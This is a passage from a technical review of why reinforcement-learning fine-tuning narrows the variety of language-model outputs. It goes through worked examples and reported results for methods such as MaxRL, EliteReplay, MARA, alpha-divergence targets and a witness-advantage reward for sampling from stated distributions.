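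They also prove that a fixed penalty can't stop the model from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy earns a sufficiently higher reward than the rest. The proof doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards, which an exact KL penalty keeps in their starting proportions. Two findings support their account. The gradients of different responses became more closely aligned before accuracy fell, and prompts that asked for particular methods became less effective. Both fit a loss of strategies, but neither shows that the loss caused the drop in accuracy.

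### Preference methods and variety in summaries

Losing variety can be acceptable in mathematics if accuracy improves, because the problems have right answers, but in open-ended writing variety often matters for its own sake. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* compares SFT, preference methods and reinforcement learning on summaries by Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. The study measured variety in meaning as 1 minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their content.

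With human-written summaries and human preferences from Reddit, this score was 0.46 after SFT alone, 0.32 after ORPO (a preference method that includes an SFT term) and 0.24 after DPO. Preference training on fixed pairs can therefore also narrow outputs.

The order changed when the researchers adapted the models to news articles, using a larger teacher model's summaries as the preferred responses and the original summaries as the rejected ones. Variety then fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the methods that learn from fixed data, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. The paper attributes the difference to the model's own samples and the KL penalty, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also covers only one model and one kind of writing.

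Much of the sameness comes from the teacher. About 10% of the summaries from a DPO model trained this way followed one template, which began with "The article discusses" and continued with what "the author argues". The teacher used the same template 10.5% of the time, and human writers used it about 0.2% of the time. A language model that judged the summaries one at a time still preferred them to the human-written ones in most cases, because each was fluent on its own.

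## Reward objectives designed to keep or match a spread of outputs

To test whether reinforcement learning inherently narrows a model's outputs, several research groups have kept the usual training loop and changed the reward or the divergence. Their results suggest that preserving a model's ability to solve problems requires a different remedy from preserving several ways to solve each one.

### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

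Let p be the chance that a model solves a given prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over prompts. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proposed maximising the average of log p instead, as likelihood training does. The logarithm expands into a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. The gradient is therefore:

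∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. On a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, the first three terms have weights of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and the weights of the whole series add up to 100. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, the first three weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the total is only 2.

| Objective | Weight at 1% success | Weight at 50% success | Ratio |
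|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large group | 10.05 | 2 | 5 |
| First 16 terms | 14.9 | 2 | 7.4 |
| First 128 terms | 72.4 | 2 | 36 |
| Full log-likelihood | 100 | 2 | 50 |

The method, MaxRL, needs only a small change to the code. A basic policy gradient adds up the gradients of the correct responses and divides by the number of responses, N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct responses, and Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average result is exactly the first N terms of the series. The practical version also subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves N − 1 terms and gives this advantage:

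Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group mean

If one response in eight is correct, MaxRL gives it an advantage of +7, while GRPO gives it +2.65. If four are correct, both methods give each of them +1. Drawing more responses makes an ordinary gradient less noisy, and in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to log p. *RL2ML* (2026) extends this exact match between estimator and objective to a wider family of objectives. None of this helps when a group contains no correct response, which happens in 85% of groups of 16 at a 1% success rate.

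Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where exact likelihood training is also possible. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched exact training, while REINFORCE barely improved on its low initial success rate. They then trained a small model to find paths through a million mazes. MaxRL with four attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and with 16 attempts it did better than GRPO with 128, at every k they measured.

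On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO brought a 360-million-parameter model to its best pass@1 after about ten passes through the data, but its pass@k fell sharply. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook both methods after about 30 passes, and kept pass@k above the starting model's for much of the run. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL's pass@k was higher than both the starting model's and GRPO's in seven of eight pairings of model and mathematics benchmark. Its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to solve the same share of problems.

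Since MaxRL uses the same kind of samples and the same right-or-wrong reward as GRPO, these results are good evidence that much of the lost coverage comes from how GRPO weights prompts.

### Solvable problems and distinct solutions

Weighting prompts differently doesn't specify how a model should divide probability among the right answers to one prompt. On the four-answer prompt, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so both gradients point in the same direction. With very small steps, the model therefore follows the same path under MaxRL as under ordinary reinforcement learning, at a different speed, and B's lead over C in probability still grows.

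Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) provide an independent test in *EliteReplay*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions into database queries, using 5,000 questions from the BIRD data set. A program ran each query to check its result, and they classified the correct queries into strategies by grammatical structure. The table shows results from 128 samples per question.

| Training | Pass@128, % | Distinct correct strategies per question |
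|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of varied samples (EliteReplay) | 74.8 | 9.1 |
| SFT on varied samples, then GRPO | 68.5 | 3.0 |

The starting model's pass@128 was 73.6%, so MaxRL kept the model from losing questions it could solve. MaxRL produced fewer strategies than the starting model but twice as many as GRPO, perhaps because it puts less weight on questions the model already answers reliably. Moussa and colleagues' own method, EliteReplay, kept 62% of the starting model's correct strategies on BIRD, while none of the methods they compared it with kept more than 39%.

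Before training, EliteReplay uses the starting model to search for correct queries of different kinds, and stores at most one of each kind per question. During GRPO, it adds an SFT loss on these stored queries, with 5% of the total weight. Running SFT on them first and then GRPO alone gave no lasting benefit, because GRPO removed the variety here unless the SFT loss continued throughout. An earlier SFT stage may therefore not be enough to supply variety for reinforcement learning to use.

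A model that has lost strategies can miss valid readings of an ambiguous question. For example, "employees of a department" could mean current employees or everyone who ever worked there. On questions with two valid readings, the starting model covered both within 128 samples 37.0% of the time. The figure was 4.2% after GRPO, 27.0% after EliteReplay, and at most 14.2% after the other methods compared. All of these results come from one model and one kind of task.

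### Reward gaps, β and the shape of the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues look for the cause of narrowing in the optimum itself. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, and the ratio between any two responses under it has a simple form:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001 the optimum makes the better one e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. In practice, this distribution has a single peak, even if people would consider both responses good. If the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the two probabilities, so weakening the penalty never makes a rare correct response more likely relative to a common one.

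When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two responses equally likely. Suppose B has a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 1.1, and C is half as likely as B under the reference model. The two are then equally likely at β = 0.1/log 2, or about 0.144. With β = 1, C is only 0.55 times as likely as B, and with β = 0.01 it is about 11,000 times as likely. Whether the optimum has one peak or two depends on the reward gap relative to β.

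This accounts well for narrowing under graded rewards, such as scores from a learned reward model, but less well for narrowing under right-or-wrong rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues call an optimum multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so an optimum that preserves a very uneven starting distribution counts as collapsed. But preserving that distribution cannot make a model lose methods it used before training. The equal-reward result therefore explains why reinforcement learning fails to widen a distribution, but something else, such as the drift between B and C, must cause the narrowing.

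*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but proves only that every response keeps a probability above zero. A response can meet this condition and still be 10⁴³ times less likely than another, in which case nobody would ever sample it.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), chooses rewards that make all good responses equally likely at the optimum. Among the sampled responses that score at least a threshold τ, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets this reward:

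r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. On the four-answer prompt with β = 0.5, B is the anchor and keeps a reward of 1, while C's reward rises to 1 + 0.5 log 2, or 1.35. At the new optimum, B and C each have a probability of 0.445, A has 0.100 and D has 0.010.

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, while many MARA runs produced both about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The few that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum of their objective, because with equal rewards that optimum still makes 1 more likely than 2. Their collapse looks more like the result of chance in early sampling, which training amplified.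 MARA also corrects this kind of collapse, so its success doesn't show that the optimum was the cause.

MARA's gains were smaller on less artificial tasks. In open-ended chat, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of answer at the start, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 after GRPO and was no higher after MARA. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found slightly more molecules above the reward thresholds, with about the same structural variety.

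For long responses, MARA's optimum could also spread probability very unevenly over methods of solution. It spreads probability evenly over good texts, and one method may have vastly more possible wordings than another.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. On the four-answer prompt, B's reward becomes 1/0.30 and C's becomes 1/0.15. The average first pushes on their logits are then +0.4 and +0.7, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning pushes B up twice as hard as C. The pushes stop when B and C each have a probability of one half. This reverses the drift, provided that the trainer can group responses into outcomes and estimate each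 outcome's probability.

*Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of the same idea. The method reduces a response's advantage when the model is already confident in it, judging confidence from the roughly 20% of tokens where the model is least certain. For Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks was 23.6% before training, 37.6% after GRPO and 43.3% after the new method. The corresponding pass@32 figures were 57.1%, 54.7% and 68.5%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 probably understates what the starting model could solve with more varied attempts, but the comparison with GRPO used the same settings, and neither method had a KL penalty.

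### Changing the divergence

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, first define a target distribution and then choose how to train the model towards it. Their target is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches this same distribution as β goes to zero. But the reverse KL to this distribution is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer.

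They use a family of measures called α-divergences instead. As α approaches 0, the measure becomes the forward KL, which penalises missing any right answer. As α approaches 1, it becomes the reverse KL, which penalises wrong answers most. With p for the target probability and π for the model's current one, each sampled response gets this reward:

reward = the smaller of (p/π)^(1−α) − 1 and 10

The cap limits the noise from responses that the model rarely produces. Computing p also requires the starting model's success rate on the prompt, which the method estimates from the sampled responses.

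The table applies the formula to the four-answer prompt after the five GRPO steps calculated earlier, when B had already gained on C.

| Answer | Current probability | Target | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.168 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, right | 0.602 | 0.667 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.0001 |
| C, right | 0.190 | 0.333 | +0.75 | +0.32 | +0.0006 |
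| D, wrong | 0.039 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, B and C receive almost the same reward, and the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning. At α = 0, C receives far more because it is further below its target, and the average push on each logit is the target minus the current probability, +0.065 for B and +0.143 for C. SFT on the starting model's correct answers would give exactly the same push, although here the samples come from the current model.

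Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They tested it on 200 other problems, with 256 attempts at each. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it at 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, the new method had the highest pass@256 of any method tested and a considerably higher pass@1 than the starting model. With α of 0.995 or more, it matched the pass@1 of the reinforcement learning methods and usually kept more coverage. No setting was best on both pass@1 and coverage, so choosing α means trading one against the other.

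Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* agrees and also proposes approximating forward KL. However, the GRPO run that lost coverage had β = 0, so it had no target that distinguished between right answers. When Kruszewski and colleagues gave GRPO a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), it improved fewer problems but made only about three unsolvable, much like the run with α = 0.25. By their own account, the run with the penalty also minimised a reverse KL. The experiment therefore supports having a target as much as changing the divergence.

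Forward KL was less successful in one test where it was used as a penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for replacing the usual penalty with other divergences, and Moussa and colleagues tested a version that applies a forward-KL penalty to questions the starting model already answers reliably. Its pass@128 was 68% to 69%, about the same as GRPO's. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a possible reason: adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward does not produce the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition that forward KL covers every peak may not hold.

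### When the model cannot represent the target

There may also be no setting of the model's weights that produces the target distribution. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studied a case small enough to calculate exactly. A model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the output is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it chooses the last token without access to the first.

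With β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, three of the nine correct sequences. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Copying the previous token is the easiest way for this model to produce a correct sequence, and when β is small, a gain in correctness outweighs almost any loss of variety. Minimising forward KL kept the model much closer to the filtered target, but the model was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the 35% before training.

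Real language models are far more flexible than this one, although Dymetman cites proofs that they can't represent some filtered distributions either. Even when Dymetman let the model see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the target exactly, gradient training from the starting model still collapsed at small β. The steep early gain from correct outputs led training away from the optimum, as with the drift between B and C.

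### Sampling from a stated distribution

Some tasks, such as simulating survey respondents, need a model to produce a spread of outputs. Current models do this badly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single response, it gave the right percentages. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. On some prompts the leading option's logit was more than 14 above the next, so restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

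Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the answers of OLMo-2, an open model, and the stated distribution after each training stage. Averaged over five targets, the distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning added the least, though it also came last and the stages used different data. The distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, whose developers describe fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining on code did not increase the distance in a Qwen model, so further training does not always have this effect.

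Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used GRPO to correct the problem. An ordinary reward cannot correct it, because heads and tails are both valid results of a coin flip. Scoring a whole group by how closely its mix of outcomes matches the target gives every response in the group the same score, so none has an advantage. Splitting 256 responses into four subgroups and comparing their scores also failed, and the median error was the same as the untrained model's.

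Their reward, called the witness advantage, depends on each response's own outcome:

rᵢ = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − share of the other responses with that outcome)

Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of eight responses contains four heads and four tails. For each heads response, three of the other seven are heads, so it gets a reward of 2 × (0.70 − 0.43) = +0.54. Each tails response gets −0.26. After GRPO subtracts the group average, the advantages are +0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails, so heads becomes more likely.

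Without that subtraction, the reward on average lowers the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which here is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. Subtracting the average slightly pushes the model towards fewer outcomes. With the groups of 64 used in these experiments, this moves the optimum for a flexible model by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

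Using only the sign of the reward worked about as well as using the full reward on most targets, but failed when many outcomes had small target probabilities. On those targets, the median distance was 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full reward. With 64 samples, the sign can show whether a rare outcome appeared, but not whether its probability should be 0.1% or 1%.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for about an hour on one GPU. The table shows results on 100 target distributions from families absent from the training data. Excess error is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws.

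| Method | Median excess error | MMLU, % | IFEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| SFT on the full target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| GRPO with the witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

SFT matched the training targets more closely and did better on new settings of familiar distributions, with an excess error of 0.094 against 0.161 for the witness advantage. The witness advantage did slightly better on unfamiliar families of distributions and preserved the model's other abilities. On stated survey results and draws from urns, it also removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on test prompts, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

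The model still learns from this reward only if its samples vary. If all eight responses are heads, each earns −0.6, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Groups of 64 make this less likely, since an outcome with a probability of 5% is missing from only about 4% of them, but a model as certain as GPT-4o was in the 70–30 test would still learn almost nothing from GRPO. The method also needs a known target distribution over a finite list of outcomes, which is available for survey answers but usually not for the possible solutions to a mathematics problem.
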